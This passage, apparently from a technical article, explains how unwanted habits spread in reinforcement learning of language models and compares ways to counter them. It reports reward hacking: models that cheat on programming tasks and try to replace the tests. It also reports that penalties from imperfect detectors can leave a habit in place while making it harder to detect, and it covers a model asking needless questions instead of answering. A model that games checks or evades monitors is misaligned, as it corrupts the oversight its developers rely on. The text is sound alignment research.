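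If the developer wants the habit in at most 5 per cent of responses, removing the reward gap is enough while the habit is still below that level. Once the habit exceeds 5 per cent, removing the gap only stops further growth, so the developer has to reverse the gap to make the habit rarer. The table assumes the reversed gap is the same size as the original.

| Prevalence when the developer acts | Updates since the start | Further updates to return to 5% |
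|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,080 | 0 |
| 10% | 2,370 | 290 |
| 50% | 2,700 | 620 |
| 95% | 3,330 | 1,240 |
| 99% | 5,410 | 3,330 |

Acting before the run takes even less work, because it requires only a few dozen scored groups and a change to the reward. Late in the run, a larger penalty speeds up the correction only to a point, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation limits the size of g and most groups no longer contain a response without the habit.

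SFT on responses without the habit works better at that stage because it lowers the log-odds in proportion to p, the habit's prevalence. When prevalence is 99 per cent, this factor is 0.99, whereas the factor under the softmax rule, p(1 − p), is about 0.01.

### Changing the reward gap

Reflection AI trained Beam on some tasks that required it to ask a simulated user for missing information, and Beam then started asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. To correct this, the company added two graders to the reward for helpfulness. One penalised unnecessary content, including follow-up questions, and the other penalised withholding content, for example by asking for clarification instead of answering. The weight of each penalty depended on how often the grader's flags agreed with human labels. The unnecessary questions became less common.

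Removing the direct reward for a behaviour may not stop it if related behaviour still earns reward. *Steering RL Training* used a detector to flag cheating, then either penalised the flagged responses or screened them out of the update. With a perfect detector, the penalty kept cheating at about zero, but screening allowed it to rise slowly to 0.9 per cent. The model also tried to replace the tests in some responses that solved the problem correctly. Screening did not remove these responses, so training continued to reinforce the attempts.

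Imperfect detectors gave less consistent results. When the researchers penalised responses using simulated labels with 90 per cent accuracy, cheating took over in one of three runs and averaged 15 per cent across them. A detector based on the model's internal activity was only about 80 per cent accurate during training, yet a penalty based on it prevented cheating in every run. Less accurate detectors also tended to make the model worse at programming, because they penalised more honest answers. Shapira and colleagues' minimal reward correction would have the same weakness.

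### When a penalty hides a habit

A penalty acts only on the cases that the detector finds. Suppose a habit appears in 10 per cent of responses, and the detector always misses one form of it, which appears in 1 per cent. The penalty gives the detectable form, at 9 per cent, a negative reward gap, but the undetectable form still has a positive one. The detector's count falls towards zero while the undetectable form spreads. Insecticides have a similar effect when they kill susceptible insects and leave resistant ones to breed.

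If the detector instead misses a random tenth of all cases, every form of the habit can be penalized, and a large enough penalty will make the whole habit rarer. Which cases a detector gets wrong can therefore matter more than how many. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that penalties from imperfect detectors can leave a habit in place but make it harder to detect, and that a detector's accuracy before training poorly predicts how well it works during training. In the earlier *Steering RL Training* experiments, detector accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points in runs where cheating spread and changed little in the others, but there were too few runs to establish the cause.

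A developer therefore needs a second check that is not part of the reward. Reflection AI relied on human ratings, which it collected every two weeks on 200 to 300 prompts. A habit that appears in 1 per cent of responses would show up only two or three times in a sample of that size, so detecting rare habits requires larger samples or prompts designed to bring them out.

### Changing the starting prevalence

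Making a habit rarer before reinforcement learning delays its spread, possibly beyond the end of the run, but does not change its direction.

A strong reward can spread a habit even from a very low starting prevalence. In *Steering RL Training*, each step used 256 rollouts, so at the original rate of 0.09 per cent, the model would cheat or try to cheat only about once every four steps. It still discovered the loophole within about 100 steps. Lowering the starting prevalence is also hard, because Google DeepMind found that filters on SFT data often fail.

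Changes to SFT data can have effects that appear only during reinforcement learning. When Reflection AI rewrote the reasoning in its SFT examples to be shorter and less formulaic, the model started with the same conversation score as before but improved much faster under the same reinforcement learning recipe.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

Stopping training early limits the spread of habits the reward favours, but it also limits how well the model learns the intended skills. It can still be worthwhile because much of the improvement often comes early, as it did in Cui and colleagues' runs. Reflection AI's first attempt to train Beam for helpfulness also peaked early, then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model.

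Stopping training early can also preserve a habit that later training would have reduced. If Olmo 3's developers had stopped at step 800, its rate of instrumental behaviour would have been nearly twice that of the final model.

A KL penalty can limit change without ending the run. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* applies one only to the probabilities the model gives to prompt tokens, leaving its responses unrestricted. On three tasks where ordinary training produced cheating rates of up to 100 per cent, the penalty kept cheating below 3 per cent without reducing accuracy. The method changes neither the reward nor the starting prevalence, so a forecast based only on those two would have missed its effect. The researchers' explanation is that learning to cheat depends on changes in how the network represents the task.

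### Instructing the model

An instruction to the deployed model works immediately and requires no training, which made it a convenient way to curb mentions of goblins in Codex. But it leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the habit can return wherever the instruction is missing.

In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model in training prompts that an unwanted behaviour is acceptable, so that it learns to associate the behaviour with that instruction. They then leave the instruction out when they deploy the model. In *Steering RL Training*, some runs ended with little cheating once the instruction was gone, while others ended with almost as much as after ordinary training. The prompt that gave the best protection also reduced programming performance the most. The method works only if the behaviour does not carry over to prompts without the instruction, but the goblin habit spread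 well beyond the one personality whose prompt triggered the reward.
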